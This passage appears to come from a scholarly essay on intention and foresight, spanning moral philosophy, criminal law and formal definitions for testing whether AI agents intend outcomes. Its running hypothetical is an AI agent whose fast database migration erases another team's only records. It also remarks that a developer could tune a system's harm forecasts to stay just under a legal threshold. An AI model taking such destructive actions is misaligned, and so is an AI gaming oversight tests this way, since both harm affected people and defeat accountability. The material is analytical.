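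The classic example comes from obstetrics before surgery was safe. A foetus is stuck in the birth canal, and the woman will die unless the doctor crushes its skull. The doctor might say that he intends only to make the skull smaller. If the foetus somehow survived, he would still have achieved everything he wanted, so by the test of failure its death is a side-effect. Philosophers usually compare him with a doctor who removes a pregnant woman's cancerous womb, knowing that the foetus will die. Most people who accept the distinction between intending and foreseeing want to say that the first doctor intends the death and the second does not.

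One proposed solution is that a person intends whatever her aim logically entails. Duff's example is a man who hides a corpse. He must intend to prevent its burial, because if someone buries it, he has failed to hide it. But this rule does not cover the first doctor because, as Roughley observes in *The Double Failure of ‘Double Effect’*, crushing a skull does not logically entail killing. A looser rule, on which people intend whatever their aim is certain to cause, would cover the first doctor, but it would also cover the second. Duff also doubts the logical rule because, in his beheading example, the intention to kill is clearer than the logical link between beheading and death that is supposed to explain it.

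Another solution is to let other people decide which descriptions count. Anscombe complained that people who used double effect relied on an "absurd device" of choosing the description that suited them. A man cannot say that he is only moving a knife through space if somebody's neck is there. Chappell (2013), in *What have I done?*, develops this into a general rule. Other people can normally see what someone intends, as when a thirsty man walks into a bar, and the ordinary shared understanding of an action determines what the person doing it intends. Unless the first doctor is bizarrely ignorant of anatomy, he intends to kill. Otherwise, Chappell argues, a guard at a death camp could say that he intended only to mix two chemicals and keep his job.

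Chappell's rule gives the right answer about the guard, but it makes intention depend on judgements that may have little to do with the person's plan. Duff describes a Mr Hills, who impeded an arrest because he thought the police officer had the wrong man. Hills said he meant to assist the police, but the court convicted him of wilful obstruction, in effect treating the impeding and the obstructing as one act. Duff thinks this depended on who should have the authority to decide what a police officer's duty is. The rule also has trouble with the second doctor and Strategic Bomber. An observer who knows the facts may well say that each of them is killing someone, so explaining why neither intends to kill requires some other way to tell an aim from a side-effect.

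The philosopher Jonathan Bennett showed that the same problem affects the two bombers. Terror Bomber only needs the enemy to believe that the children are dead, so his plan would work just as well if they were safe in a deep shelter until the surrender.

The used variant of the migration case has a similar gap. The agent has to delete the files because the fast plan needs disk space, but the plan would work equally well if the other team had a copy elsewhere. Strictly, then, the agent intends to delete the files but does not intend to deprive the team of its records. Logical entailment does not close this gap, because deleting a file does not entail that nobody has a copy. Ordinary understanding does close it if the agent knows that the files are the only copy. People would say that a technician who knowingly deleted the only copy had destroyed the records on purpose, and few would accept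 the defense that he intended only to delete the files.

### Second-degree intent and *dolus eventualis*

German criminal law divides intent into three forms, and other civil-law countries have similar schemes. A person has direct intent in the first degree if the result is his purpose, and in the second degree if he knows his action is certain to cause it, even if he would rather avoid it. The second degree is close to oblique intention in English law and to knowledge in the Model Penal Code, but German lawyers treat it as a full form of intent.

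The third form, *dolus eventualis*, covers a person who foresees a harm only as possible and reconciles himself to it. If he foresees the same possibility but seriously trusts that the harm will not happen, he is only consciously negligent. The probability he foresees is evidence of his attitude, but no fixed threshold separates the two categories.

The leading case concerns two men who wanted to rob an acquaintance. They thought of choking him unconscious with a leather strap, but decided against it because it might kill him, and chose to knock him out with a sandbag instead. When the sandbag burst during the attack, they used the strap after all, and he died. In 1955 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, upheld the finding that they had killed him intentionally. It held that a person can approve of a result "in the legal sense" even if he does not want it, provided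 he resigns himself to it for the sake of his aim.

A sceptic may doubt that this resignation adds anything to the robbers' decision to use a strap they knew could kill. If everyone who makes such a decision has accepted the death, "acceptance" just means going ahead despite the known risk.

Roughley thinks acceptance is a real attitude. In his example, Gill drinks several gins to get drunk, knowing that she risks a terrible hangover. She cannot regard the hangover as she might regard tomorrow's weather, because it depends on her choice. She opts for the drunkenness and the risk together, aiming at one and accepting the other. But Roughley also says that any minimally rational person in her position *must* accept the risk. That helps the sceptic, because a court that has proved foresight, action and minimal rationality needs no further proof of acceptance.

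Rozeboom provides better evidence that acceptance is separate from belief. He argues that "deliberate toleration", a term he borrows from the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, requires more than belief. Suppose a person discovers a serious downside to her plan after she has decided on it. She believes immediately that the plan has this downside, but she may not yet be willing to accept it, and she may start deliberating again. For a time, at least, she has the belief without the acceptance. The father who goes to the interview may never reach acceptance.

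But the father still leaves his child at school, and his reluctance to face this does little to excuse him. If the law required acceptance in Rozeboom's sense, it would reward people for not thinking their decisions through.

The German jurist Reinhard Frank proposed asking whether the person would still have acted if he had been certain of the harm, which avoids having to look for a feeling. Duff raises the same question about a version of Barrett who thinks the deaths probable. If Barrett would have called off the explosion had he been certain that people would die, perhaps he was not wholeheartedly "willing to kill", though Duff leaves the matter open. Roughley's discussion of Gill suggests the objection that what someone would have chosen in other circumstances does not change what she actually chose. The test would also help a robber who truthfully said that he would never have used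 the strap if he had known it would kill.

The robbers' earlier choice is more informative, because they first rejected the strap on the ground that it could kill the man, then used it anyway. They saw the danger, treated it as a reason not to use the strap, and went ahead, and a court can establish each of these facts without asking how they felt.

As a harm approaches certainty, acceptance matters less, because a person can no longer trust that the harm will not happen. The forecast in the migration case was 99%, so a human technician would have direct intent in the second degree in both the ignored and the weighed variants. If the forecast were 30%, a German court would have to ask whether he had reconciled himself to the loss or had trusted that it would not happen.

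### Does the difference matter morally?

The doctrine of double effect treats aiming at a harm as morally different from knowingly tolerating it. Catholic philosophers trace the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defense if he does not intend the death. In its usual modern form, the doctrine permits an action with a good and a bad effect if it meets four conditions. The act itself must be good or neutral, the agent must not intend the bad effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the good must be great enough to compensate for the bad.

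In *Plans and their Accomplishment*, Pruss gives a case where the doctrine seems right. A company makes a rubella vaccine, knowing that it will prevent much illness and that a few patients will die of side-effects. If the benefit is large enough, the company is not to blame for those deaths. Few people would say the same of a company that killed a few patients in order to save others, even if the numbers were identical. Unlike Sidgwick's definition of intention, the doctrine explains this difference.

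Chappell uses the doctrine of double effect to limit what people are responsible for. When a terrorist kills hostages because the authorities refuse to pay a ransom, most people hold the terrorist responsible, even though the authorities foresaw the deaths. *Intention, Character, and Double Effect* defends the doctrine differently, arguing that people have a closer relation to the effects they intend than to those they only foresee, and that their choices also shape their characters. Hills (2007), in *Intentions, Foreseen Consequences and the Doctrine of Double Effect*, uses Bratman's account of intention to distinguish intended effects from merely foreseen ones, as the doctrine requires.

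Critics of the doctrine, including Judith Jarvis Thomson, argue that whether an action is permissible does not depend on the agent's intention. Suppose a general has to decide whether a pilot may bomb the munitions plant. He needs to know what the raid will destroy and how many people it will kill, but it would be strange for him to ask what the pilot intends. Enoch has a similar test. If someone already knows how many people will die under each option, it seems inappropriate to ask whether their deaths will be a means or a side-effect.

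William FitzPatrick defends the doctrine by arguing that whether an action is permissible depends on the intention with which someone *could* perform it. A pilot could bomb the plant without intending any deaths, so the raid may be permissible even if this particular pilot hates children. Enoch answers that what an agent could intend depends on which effects cause which. The causal structure of the raid then determines whether it is permissible, and intention becomes irrelevant.

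But causal structure alone gives strange results, as one of Roughley's cases shows. A pilot bombs a munitions depot to shorten the war, foreseeing that children nearby will die. The enemy surrenders, but only because the children died. Their deaths were in fact a means to peace, although the pilot never planned it. If the doctrine forbids harm that is in fact a means, the raid was wrong because it ended the war, and it would have been permissible if it had achieved nothing.

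In *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, Di Nucci doubts that the example of the two bombers supports the doctrine. If both pilots believe that bombing the plant would help as much as bombing the school, Terror Bomber has no good reason to choose the school, and this may be what is wrong with him. If they have different beliefs about what would work, Strategic Bomber might also have bombed the school had he shared Terror Bomber's.

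Bratman's three roles suggest a reason to care about aims that withstands some of these objections. Terror Bomber has to try to stop the children from escaping, while Strategic Bomber can let them go. The expected number of deaths is the same when both pilots take off, but if anything changes, the children are in more danger from Terror Bomber. This is a good reason to fear him more, but it does not show that Strategic Bomber is permitted to drop his bombs.

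Roughley draws a similar distinction. He thinks that how answerable a person is for a harm depends on how probable she believed it was, and that her attitude towards it is a separate matter for moral judgement. He states neither principle in terms of intention. On this view, the 99% forecast is enough to make a technician answerable for the lost records in every variant, and the variants differ only in what his choice shows about him.

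### What tolerance requires

A person can tolerate something only if she has something against it. On Rozeboom's account, people tolerate costs, where a cost is any feature of an option that gives a reason against taking it. A person who foresees an effect but does not count it as a cost is therefore not tolerating it.

Pruss (2018) distinguishes tolerating a harm from aiming at it through the case of Alice, who foresees a chief executive's death and cannot help feeling gleeful about it. If she would go to some trouble to prevent the death, that is strong evidence that she does not intend it and is, on balance, against it. But a callous Alice who did not care whether he died, and would take no trouble to prevent it, would not intend his death either, any more than she intends to crack the pavement by walking on it.

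The agent in the weighed variant is like the first Alice, at least in its choices, because it counted the expected loss against the fast plan. The agent in the ignored variant is like the callous Alice. If both agents had a third plan that was as quick as the fast plan but harmless to the records, the agent that weighed the loss would take it, while the other would have no reason to prefer it to the fast plan.

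Strictly speaking, then, only the agent in the weighed variant tolerates the erasure. It would be perverse to think better of the other agent for that reason. German courts avoid this result by treating indifference to a foreseen death as enough for *dolus eventualis*, and Duff avoids it by asking what a person *ought* to have attended to.

Tolerating a harm also doesn't require much concern about it. Duff discusses a terrorist who gives a warning because she wants her bomb to explode, if possible, without killing anyone. She does more than tolerate the deaths, because each one means her plan has partly failed. An agent that merely tolerates a harm need not make such an effort to prevent it. If it would delay the migration by one second to save the other team's records, but not by two, it still counts their loss against the migration.

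## Can intention be defined so that an algorithm can be tested for it?

Duff's test of failure depends on what would have happened without the effect, and Bratman's comparison of the two bombers depends on what each pilot would have done if the children had moved. Readers can work out both by imagining the people involved. For an algorithm, an engineer has to write down the effects the algorithm predicts for each action and the value it assigns to each effect. Several computer scientists have defined intention in terms of these predictions and values. Their definitions give clear results in simple cases, but the results depend on choices the engineer makes before running the test.

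No proposed definition of intention has won general acceptance. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls a consensus on the formal definition an open problem, and notes that a well-known textbook on multi-agent systems described the attempt to find one as "the road to hell".

### Causal models and expected utility

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that sets its value from the values of the variables that affect it. The migration case needs three variables: the plan (fast or slow), the records (erased or not) and the time the migration takes. The records depend on the plan and on chance, with a 99% probability of erasure under the fast plan and 1% under the slow plan. In the ignored and weighed variants, the time depends only on the plan, at 20 minutes for the fast one and 70 for the slow one. In the used variant, the time depends on the records, because erasing them frees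 the disk space. The migration then takes 20 minutes if the records are erased and 70 if they are not.

An engineer can use such a model to work out what would happen if something interfered. Suppose a faulty disk were going to wipe the records whichever plan the agent chose. The engineer deletes the rule for the records, sets them to "erased" and recalculates everything that depends on them. Someone who only learned that the records were gone would conclude that the agent had probably chosen the fast plan, but a faulty disk is no evidence about the plan.

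Utility is a number that measures how good a complete outcome is by the agent's own standard. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An agent that maximises expected utility takes the action with the highest expected utility.

Suppose the agent's reward, which is also its utility, is 100 minus the number of minutes taken. In the ignored variant, the fast plan scores 80 and the slow plan 30. In the weighed variant, the agent also subtracts 40 if the records are lost. The fast plan then has an expected score of 80 − 0.99 × 40 = 40.4, and the slow plan 30 − 0.01 × 40 = 29.6, so the agent still takes the fast plan. It would switch to the slow plan if it subtracted more than about 51 for the loss.

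### Guaranteeing the outcome

An agent that maximises utility chooses an action because it does better than the alternatives. To find out whether a particular outcome was part of the reason, an engineer can suppose that the outcome would occur whatever the agent did. If the action then loses its advantage, the agent chose it in order to get that outcome. Otherwise, the agent had some other reason.

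*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Bob would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, he would have no reason to burn down his garage, so he does intend to get the payment.

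Duff's test works in the opposite direction: we suppose the effect does not occur and check whether the action has failed. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2015) used a similar method to define intention formally. The engineer prevents an outcome from taking the value it has in the best result the agent foresees, then checks whether the agent's best policy changes. Both methods give the same verdicts in the migration case.

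### The definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner

The guarantee test needs some refinement when an agent has several reasons for acting. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) describe Louis, who plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus is about to have lunch with Sibella. Louis wants both of them dead, and either death alone would be reason enough to plant the bomb. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant it to kill Sibella, and vice versa. A test that guarantees one death at a time would therefore give the absurd result that he intends neither.

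Their definition deals with this by guaranteeing a group of outcomes together. Let EU(*a*) be the expected utility of action *a*. Let EU(*b*; *X* as under *a*) be the expected utility of doing *b* instead while the variables in *X* keep the values they would have had under *a*. An agent intends to affect the variables *O* by doing *a* if *O* belongs to some larger or equal set *O*′ that meets two conditions:

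- EU(*a*) ≤ the highest value of EU(*b*; *O*′ as under *a*) for any *b* in REF(*a*)
- No smaller set within *O*′ meets the first condition.

REF(*a*), the reference set, contains the alternatives that the engineer compares with *a*. In words, once the variables in *O*′ have the values that *a* would give them, some alternative is at least as good as *a*. The second condition excludes side-effects. If Louis wanted only Rufus dead, guaranteeing both deaths would remove his reason to plant the bomb, but so would guaranteeing Rufus's death alone. He therefore does not intend to affect Sibella's death.

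An agent can intend to *affect* a variable without intending the particular result that follows. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a definition of intending to *bring about* a result, which requires that the agent intend to affect the variable, think the result possible, and regard it as the best of the variable's possible values.

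Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition requires an intended result to be the best one, which causes a problem. Ward and colleagues consider a system that recommends videos and scores a point when the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best possible outcome for the system but not one that it can cause. Under the definition, the system intends the user to "watch" only while asleep, and does not intend the watching that it actually causes by showing addictive videos.

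### The definition by Ward and colleagues

Ward and colleagues replace single actions with policies. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation it might observe. They also specify the settings in which the outcome is guaranteed, where a setting is one complete way in which the chance events could turn out. An agent following policy *π* intentionally causes the outcome of *O* in a setting *e* if there are a set of variables *Y* that includes *O*, a collection of settings *W* that includes *e* for the variables in *O*, and an alternative policy *ρ* such that:

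- EU(*π*) ≤ EU(*ρ*; *Y* as under *π* in the settings *W*)
- Removing any variable from *Y*, or any setting from *W*, would make this false.

The example of a spy shows the purpose of the settings. The spy sends false signals to direct enemy submarines into minefields, but some signals never arrive. When a signal arrives and a submarine follows it, the spy intentionally causes the submarine to enter the minefield. When the signal fails and the submarine happens to enter the minefield, the spy does not intentionally cause this, because the submarine would have gone there anyway. The same reasoning applies to the user who falls asleep.

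This definition uses the agent's own causal model. In an example that Ward and colleagues adapt from Chisholm, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. In Louis's model, the pedestrian and the uncle are different people, and he did not want to hit the pedestrian, so he did not intentionally kill his uncle in this way. They also prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if, in its own model, its decision actually caused that outcome.

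They also show that an agent can intend an outcome only if the model contains a chain of causes from the agent's decision to the outcome and from the outcome to the agent's utility. In the ignored variant, no such chain runs through the erasure, because losing the records does not affect the agent's utility. In the weighed variant, one does, because the loss lowers it. Looking for this chain is a quick way to rule out intention, but finding one does not establish that the agent intended the effect.

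### The migration case in numbers

The table gives each plan's expected score, first with the agent's real forecasts and then assuming that the records will be erased under either plan.

| Variant | Fast plan | Slow plan | Lead of fast plan | Fast plan, erasure certain | Slow plan, erasure certain | Lead of fast plan, erasure certain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignored | 80 | 30 | 50 | 80 | 30 | 50 |
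| Weighed | 40.4 | 29.6 | 10.8 | 40 | −10 | 50 |
| Used | 79.5 | 30.5 | 49 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

In the used variant, the forecasts give the fast plan 79.5 and the slow plan 30.5, rather than 80 and 30, because each plan has a one-in-a-hundred chance of the less likely result. When erasure is certain, the slow plan also gets the free disk space and finishes in 20 minutes. The fast plan then loses its lead, so the agent directly intends the erasure. In the other two variants, the fast plan stays ahead by 50, so the erasure is a side-effect.

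(Strictly, the formal definitions do not make the erasure certain. They hold it at whatever it would have been under the fast plan, which means 99%. The slow plan then scores −9.6 in the weighed variant, against 40.4 for the fast plan, and both plans score 79.5 in the used variant. The verdicts are the same.)

An engineer can tell the two agents apart by how the lead changes when the erasure is guaranteed, even though a yes-or-no definition treats them alike. The lead stays at 50 in the ignored variant but rises from 10.8 to 50 in the weighed variant, because the expected loss was the main reason against the fast plan. This is a numerical version of Duff's point that people like Barrett act *despite* the harm.

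An agent can also use a harm as a means while counting it as bad. If the agent in the used variant subtracted 40 for the lost records, both plans would score 40 if erasure were certain, so the fast plan would still have no lead. The agent would therefore still directly intend the erasure, much as Terror Bomber intends deaths that he regrets.

If the agent in the weighed variant assigned a penalty of 60 to losing the records, it would choose the slow plan, which would score 29.4 to the fast plan's 20.6. If the records were then as safe under the fast plan as under the slow one, the fast plan would score 79.4 and the agent would prefer it. The agent therefore directly intends to preserve the records when the penalty is 60, but not when it is 40, although it already counts their loss as bad at 40.

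### Definitions drawn from criminal law

Both of these definitions cover only direct intention. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts instead from what courts require. He wants developers to be able to check that their systems will not intend anything that would be a crime if a person did it, and he thinks they have more chance of satisfying a court with a definition based on legal precedent than with one based on psychology or ethics. He lists twelve desiderata, which are conditions that a good definition should meet:

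1. An agent can intend only what it is aware of, or could be.
2. It must have been free to choose another action.
3. It must act, since a plan alone is not an intention.
4. Its action must cause the result.
5. It must foresee the result.
6. A directly intended result need not be likely.
7. If an agent directly intends a result, it also directly intends the necessary steps to it.
8. An agent can obliquely intend a side-effect.
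9. An agent intends the results of its future actions only if it is committed to those actions.
10. What counts is the agent's own view of what it could foresee and cause.
11. The test applies to the agent's state at the time it acted.
12. An agent can intend a result that it fails to achieve.

Under the sixth condition, an assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss, but hits his target, still directly intended to hit it. The seventh follows a 1960 English case in which a man bribed a mayor. The court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official, although his ultimate aim was to expose corruption. Ward and colleagues condense the list to seven items and argue that their own definition satisfies all but the one about side-effects.

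Under Ashton's definition, an agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, could observe or infer the result, could foresee that its action might cause the result, and had the result as an aim. The aim is explicit if the agent aims at the result or desires it, and implicit if the agent estimated that some other available action was less likely to cause the result.

The implicit form is too broad. In all three variants of the migration case, the slow plan was less likely to erase the records, so on a literal reading the agent directly intends the erasure in each. The aircraft bomber would also directly intend the deaths, because he could have left the bomb at home, but Ashton uses that case to illustrate oblique intention. The implicit form also sets no minimum probability. Someone who drives to work could foresee a crash and would be less likely to crash if she stayed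 at home, so she would directly intend any crash she had.

Ashton defends the clause as a description of what courts do when they cannot directly observe what a defendant intended. If a man aims a loaded gun at someone's head and fires, it is reasonable to conclude that he meant harm. That is a good reason to treat the choice of a more harmful action as *evidence* of an aim, but not to make it part of the definition. The clause therefore repeats the confusion between evidence and definition that troubled the English courts.

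Under a separate definition for means, an agent directly intends an intermediate result if its actions cause that result and the result is necessary for something else it directly intends. In the used variant, the erasure is necessary for moving the database within 20 minutes, but the slow plan would move the database without it. Whether the agent directly intends the erasure therefore depends on whether the engineer includes the time limit in the agent's end.

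### Oblique intention without a utility function

Ashton's definition of oblique intention requires an agent to intend some result by its action and to be almost certain that a side-effect will follow, either from the action itself or from the action together with the intended result. The second case covers plans that may fail, as the Law Commission's conditional wording does.

In a companion paper, Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, turns this into a formula. He first applies the definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner to the aircraft bomber, who gains 100 points from the insurance, would gain 1 from going shopping instead, and loses some points if the passengers die. As expected, the bomber intends to affect the payment but not the deaths. Ashton then adds a threshold *C* between 0 and 1. An agent that does *a* in order to bring about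 *O* obliquely intends a separate side-effect *S* if either of these holds:

- Pr(*S*, if the agent does *a*) > *C*
- Pr(*S* and *O*, if the agent does *a*) ÷ Pr(*O*, if the agent does *a*) > *C*

The second line gives the probability of the side-effect given that the agent gets what it wants. Ashton's example is a bomb with a 1.5% chance of exploding, a more extreme case of the poor detonator. The deaths fail the first condition but meet the second for any *C*. Ashton adds that the same is true if the police have sold the bomber a fake, because the conditions use the bomber's own probabilities and he believes the bomb might explode.

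Neither formula includes utility. An agent that hates losing the records, one that is indifferent and one that wants them gone all meet the first condition if they forecast the same probability of erasure. To apply this condition, a court must establish what the agent forecast and that it was acting for some purpose, but not what that purpose was. This is an advantage with learned systems, because nobody may know exactly what the system values. For the second condition, the court must also identify the intended result so that it can calculate how likely the side-effect was given that result.

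In the migration case, the forecast probability of erasure under the fast plan is 99%, so the erasure passes a probability test with a 95% threshold in all three variants. Under Ashton's legal definition, it is obliquely intended in all three. His formal version requires the side-effect to be separate from anything the agent directly intends, so in the used variant the erasure would count only as directly intended. This difference matters little, since direct intention is the more serious of the two.

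### The side-effect problem in logic

Logicians were trying to state rules for rational intentions before anyone wrote these causal definitions. Some of the rules are easy to accept. A rational agent does not intend both to do something and not to do it, and an agent that intends two things generally intends to do both. It is harder to say which consequences of an intended result the agent must also intend.

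Logicians often represent a state of mind by the set of possible worlds, or complete ways things might be, that fit it. On this approach, an agent intends something if it is true in every world where the agent's intentions succeed. In 1990, the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque illustrated a problem with this definition. A patient intends to have a tooth filled and knows that the filling will hurt. She is in pain in every world where she gets what she intends and her knowledge holds, so the definition wrongly implies that she intends the pain.

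The possible-worlds approach leads to something like the Identity view, though only as an accident of the mathematics. This is the side-effect problem, which Cohen and Levesque wanted to avoid. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) recounts that they defined intention as "choice with commitment" and held that agents need not intend all the side-effects they expect.

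Later logicians proposed that an agent can intend only what it is aware of. This explains why a vegan who has never heard of the ingredient cysteine may not intend to avoid it. It does not explain why the dentist's patient does not intend the pain of a filling, since the patient knows it will hurt.

Bob Beddor and Simon Goldstein proposed that an intention is an answer to a decision problem, the agent's question about what to do. They represented the problem as a division of the possible worlds into options. On this account, an agent intends a consequence only if it helps to settle which option to take. In *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025), Khaitovich and Özgün build on this proposal but object that it still fails to separate statements that are true in exactly the same worlds.

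One example is a railway clerk whose station has two platforms. A train leaves each platform every hour, and each train has a code giving its platform and hour. A customer asks for a ticket for train (2;13). The clerk knows that this train leaves from platform 2 at 13:00, but he is only looking for a ticket with the right code. He intends to give her a ticket for train (2;13), but does not intend to give her a ticket for a train from platform 2, although he knows he is doing so. If a decision problem is just a division of the possible worlds, the clerk cannot intend the first without intending the second.

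A logic that can treat two such statements differently is called hyperintensional. In the logic of Khaitovich and Özgün, a decision problem is a basic object, and a separate function specifies which statements help to solve which problems. An agent in world *w* intends *α* if and only if

*R*(*w*) ⊆ ⟦*α*⟧ and *f*(*w*) ∈ *s*(*α*).

Here *R*(*w*) is the set of worlds in which the agent's intentions succeed, ⟦*α*⟧ is the set of worlds in which *α* is true, *f*(*w*) is the problem the agent is solving, and *s*(*α*) is the set of problems that *α* at least partly solves. To intend *α*, the agent must therefore be committed to a course that makes *α* true, and *α* must help to solve the agent's problem. If an agent intends one thing and another necessarily follows from it, the agent also intends the second, provided that the second also helps to solve the problem.

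Suppose the agent in the migration case treats the 99% forecast as certain, and its problem is how to move the database quickly. The agent intends the erasure in the used variant, where erasing the records is part of the solution, but not in the ignored variant, where the erasure does nothing to solve the problem.

The weighed variant is harder. In this logic, a statement and its negation always belong to the same problems, because deciding to do something and deciding not to do it answer the same question. If the agent is also deciding whether to keep the records, then "the records are erased" counts as part of a solution. That statement is also true in every world where the fast plan succeeds, so the agent intends the erasure. An agent that never considered the records would not count as intending it. This is the same puzzle that Rozeboom raised about Strategic Bomber, since giving thought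 to a harm seems to make it intended.

An engineer could avoid this by describing the decision problem more narrowly, but the logic has no rule for choosing the description. Khaitovich and Özgün motivate their theory with the idea that people intend only what they believe they control. One of their examples is a citizen who pays her taxes knowing that the monarch will spend them on ceremonies, which she cannot prevent. The migration agent could have saved the records by taking the slow plan, so lack of control does not explain why erasing them would be unintended.

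Some AI systems store their beliefs, goals and intentions as explicit data, and a programmer can check whether these obey a given logic. Ward and colleagues point out that such frameworks usually take intention as a starting point and are hard to combine with statistical learning. A learned system has no list of intentions for the programmer to check.

### Choosing the variables and the alternatives

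The causal definitions avoid the need for such a list, but someone still has to choose the model's variables, and the problem of closeness returns in that choice. If a single variable represents the erasure, the agent in the used variant intends it. An engineer could instead use two variables, one for the deletion of the files and one for the team's loss of its records. If the deletion is guaranteed, the fast plan loses its lead. If only the loss is guaranteed, perhaps because the files have become unreadable, they still take up disk space and the fast plan keeps its lead. By this test, the agent intends only the deletion.

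The definitions' only rule for which model is right is that it should match the agent's own. This helps only if the agent has a model the engineer can read.

The result also depends on which alternatives are in the reference set. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a man can save George, save both Tom and Jim, or do nothing. He values each life at 10 points and subtracts 1 point for the trouble of either rescue. Saving Tom and Jim would also ruin his new shoes, for which he subtracts another 10.5. He saves George, for a score of 9, because saving the other two would have scored 8.5. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, he intends to save George but not to keep his shoes clean. If it also contains saving Tom and Jim, he intends both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including what society regards as the moral choice, which here is saving Tom and Jim and so gives the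 second, more damning result. An engineer who follows this suggestion has to make a moral judgement before testing what the man intends.

In the used variant, a badly chosen reference set can make the test miss a means. Suppose the engineer compares the fast plan only with leaving the database where it is, which scores 0. Guaranteeing the erasure doesn't improve that option, because free disk space is useless if nobody moves the database. Guaranteeing that the database arrives in 20 minutes is enough by itself to remove the fast plan's advantage, so the rule against unnecessary variables excludes the erasure, and the agent appears not to intend it. To detect a means that is only one step in a plan, the reference set has to include an action that would benefit if that step were guaranteed, as the slow plan would here.

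Guaranteed outcomes can also be strange. Ashton observes that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition needs a utility for every combination of values, including an insurance payment for an aircraft that never exploded. It is not obvious what utility the bomber would assign to that, or how anyone would find out.

### Choosing the threshold

The test for oblique intention depends on the threshold *C*, which Ashton leaves open. The migration agent obliquely intends the erasure if *C* is 95%, but not if it is 99.5%. English judges have never put a number on virtual certainty, and jurors do not need one, but a programmer has to choose one. A developer who knows the number could train or adjust a system so that its forecasts of harm stay just below it.

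The result also depends on how much behaviour the test covers at once. An agent that always chooses the slow plan has only a 1% chance of erasing records in each migration. Over 500 migrations with independent risks, the chance that it erases somebody's records at least once is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. This careful agent stays far below the threshold when the test is applied to each migration separately, but when the test is applied to its whole policy, the agent obliquely intends that some team will lose its records. A vaccine company is in the same position when it knows that a few of its many patients will die. In a criminal trial, it makes sense to judge a person's decisions separately, but a developer who releases one trained policy to thousands of customers has in effect made a single decision about all of them.

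Ashton's formula also doesn't require the action to *cause* the side-effect, although his legal definition does. As written, it covers anything in the model that is likely enough to happen if the agent acts. If another program were going to wipe the records at midnight regardless, an agent that moved the database in the afternoon would obliquely intend the wiping. Ashton himself notes a milder oddity, that the bomber obliquely intends not to go shopping. Requiring the side-effect to be much less likely under some alternative action would exclude the midnight case but not the shopping case.

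### Agents that do not maximise utility

The tests for direct intention assume that the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose an agent instead takes the first plan it finds that scores at least 25, and in the used variant it finds the fast plan first. The calculation is the same as before, and the fast plan loses its lead when the erasure is certain. But this agent never compared the plans, and it would have taken the slow plan, which scores 30.5, if it had found that one first. The test therefore identifies a reason for a preference that the agent did not have.

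Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural definition of intention that can be applied without knowing the agent's utility. An agent intended an outcome if it changes its policy when an observer fixes that outcome. They prove that this agrees with their original definition if the agent maximises expected utility however the observer alters the situation, and departs from the alternative policy only when doing so strictly increases its expected utility. They have also tried the behavioural test on trained systems.

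The assumption about strict gains matters in the migration case. When the erasure is certain in the used variant, both plans score 80, so the agent has no reason to change. If it keeps the fast plan out of habit, the observer will wrongly conclude that it did not intend the erasure. Adding a small penalty to the fast plan, such as one extra minute, would break the tie and show whether the agent intended the erasure.

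The behavioural definition may also apply to anything that adapts to changes, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge. They think it fits better the more a system behaves like a rational agent. A thermostat switches off the heating when the sun warms the room, so by this definition it intended the room to be warm. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward's definition but applies it to a system's design, so that an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. This works for a thermostat, whose designer knew what each part was for, but it is less useful for a learned system, because training can produce a strategy that no designer had in mind.

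With a language-model agent, fixing an outcome often means telling the agent about it. An observer might add a line to the task saying that the other team's records are due to be wiped tonight anyway. If the agent then abandons the fast plan, it may be because it no longer needs to free the disk space itself, or because the new line drew its attention to records it had been ignoring and it stopped to check with their owners.

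## Can a learned system foresee the effects of its actions?

Oblique intention requires foresight, whichever view of it a court takes. The migration example assumes that the agent predicts a 99% chance of the erasure. A real learned system may contain no such estimate, or may contain one that has no effect on what the system does. An engineer who looks for foresight in a machine could find any of four things.

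| What the engineer finds | In the migration case | Nearest human case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stored forecast | Before acting, the agent computes a 99% chance of erasure | A technician has the loss in mind as he starts the script |
| A forecast on request | The agent computes nothing about the records, but would predict their loss if someone asked | A technician would see the danger if a colleague mentioned it, but it never occurs to him |
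| A guiding forecast | The agent computes the 99% chance, and this lowers the fast plan's score | A technician hesitates over the loss before going ahead |
| An absorbed correlation | Plans like the fast one earned less in training, so the agent rates them lower, with no forecast of why | A man avoids a café after several bad evenings there and cannot say what was wrong |

A stored forecast seems to be enough for oblique intention, even if it does not affect what the system does. The aircraft bomber obliquely intends the passengers' deaths, although knowing that they will die does not affect his decision. A correlation absorbed in training is not enough, because it is not a forecast of any particular effect.

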